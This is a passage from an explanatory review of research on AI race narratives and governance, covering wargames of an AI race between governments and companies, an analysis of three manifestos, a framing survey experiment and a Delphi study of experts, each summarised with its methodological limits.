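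Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. The facilitator could then ask each party privately whether it was keeping its word, and usually at least one wasn't. The side that was behind sometimes attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Company teams often lectured governments about safety while neglecting it themselves. No team ever delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although facilitators offered the choice almost every time. Games went better when players agreed to pause before anyone had developed AI that advanced.

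Governments often tried to take control of companies towards the end of the games. The Chinese government and its company tended to act as one team without being told to, and China could nationalise the company. The American government more often formed a partnership, which tended to leave the final decision about deployment to the company. Nationalisation combined with an international agreement gave players their best chance of a good ending, but this happened in only a few games, and deception could still break the agreement.

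Some of these results come from the game's rules. An American attempt at nationalisation had to pass extra checks that represented opposition in Congress or the courts, so the finding that nationalisation is harder in the United States partly reflects the designers' assumptions. They also made AI progress faster than they expected in reality, and designed the game so that companies would outpace any government that didn't plan ahead.

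The players weren't typical officials. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked on AI or its governance or were training to do so, and most of the games took place in Europe or the United States. The facilitators thought that players portraying China took safety at least as seriously as those portraying the United States, but this is better evidence of how mostly Western players imagine the Chinese government than of how it would act. Three people designed the game, ran it and wrote up what they remembered, and they had written records from only 17 games.

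Players' choices in a game don't prove that governments would do the same. These games also can't show the effect of talking about a race, because every group played a game about a race. A better test would tell half the groups that they were in a race and the other half that they shared a safety problem, under otherwise identical rules. Even then, 43 games would be too few to detect anything but a very large effect. If about half the games in each condition normally ended in an agreement, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 30 percentage points.

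### Manifestos, a survey experiment and a panel of experts

Oldenburg and Papyshev looked for the influence of ideas in texts, choosing one manifesto-style document for each of their three camps: a statement of the problem by MIRI, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harm AI does today. They compared the writers' visions of the future, social values, views of technology and beliefs about how much people can change. They found that all three writers treat the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the writer's remedy.

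Oldenburg and Papyshev point to assumptions in government policy that resemble those in the manifestos. Biden's executive order, for instance, treated the amount of compute in a training run as a sign of danger, which assumes that more compute brings more capability and so more risk. But officials could have got that idea from engineers or from AI companies' published results. Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviewing the people involved. They studied one text per camp and have no evidence about who read it, so the resemblance doesn't prove that any manifesto affected any government.

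In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested the effect of framing by surveying 2,000 American adults and randomly varying what they read about an AI arms race with China. Some read a nationalist message, some read about the risks of an arms race, some read about humanity's common interests, and a control group read none of these. All were then asked how far they agreed with investing more in military AI and with cooperating with China. People who had read about the risks agreed more with cooperation than with investment, while the other groups supported the two about equally. So framing can shift opinion a little, at least immediately after people read it. Officials regularly hear both sides of the argument and have careers at stake, so they may be much harder to persuade.

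The experts in a European study thought the perception of a race gets in the way of global governance. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used a Policy Delphi, a multi-round survey meant to bring out disagreements rather than settle them. The researchers invited 203 experts and 29 answered, 22 in the first round and 19 in the second, both in mid-2024. Of those who answered, 86 per cent considered strong global institutions for AI by 2030 desirable, but only about a quarter thought them likely. One respondent wanted Europe to escape the "AI race mentality" and ask what its citizens need.

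The low expectations behind that gap could also be self-fulfilling. If officials are sure that a treaty will fail, they won't pay for inspectors or spend years building trust, which makes failure more likely. The study can't show whether this is happening, because only five respondents in each round were policymakers, and the researchers asked what respondents expected, not how their expectations affected their work.
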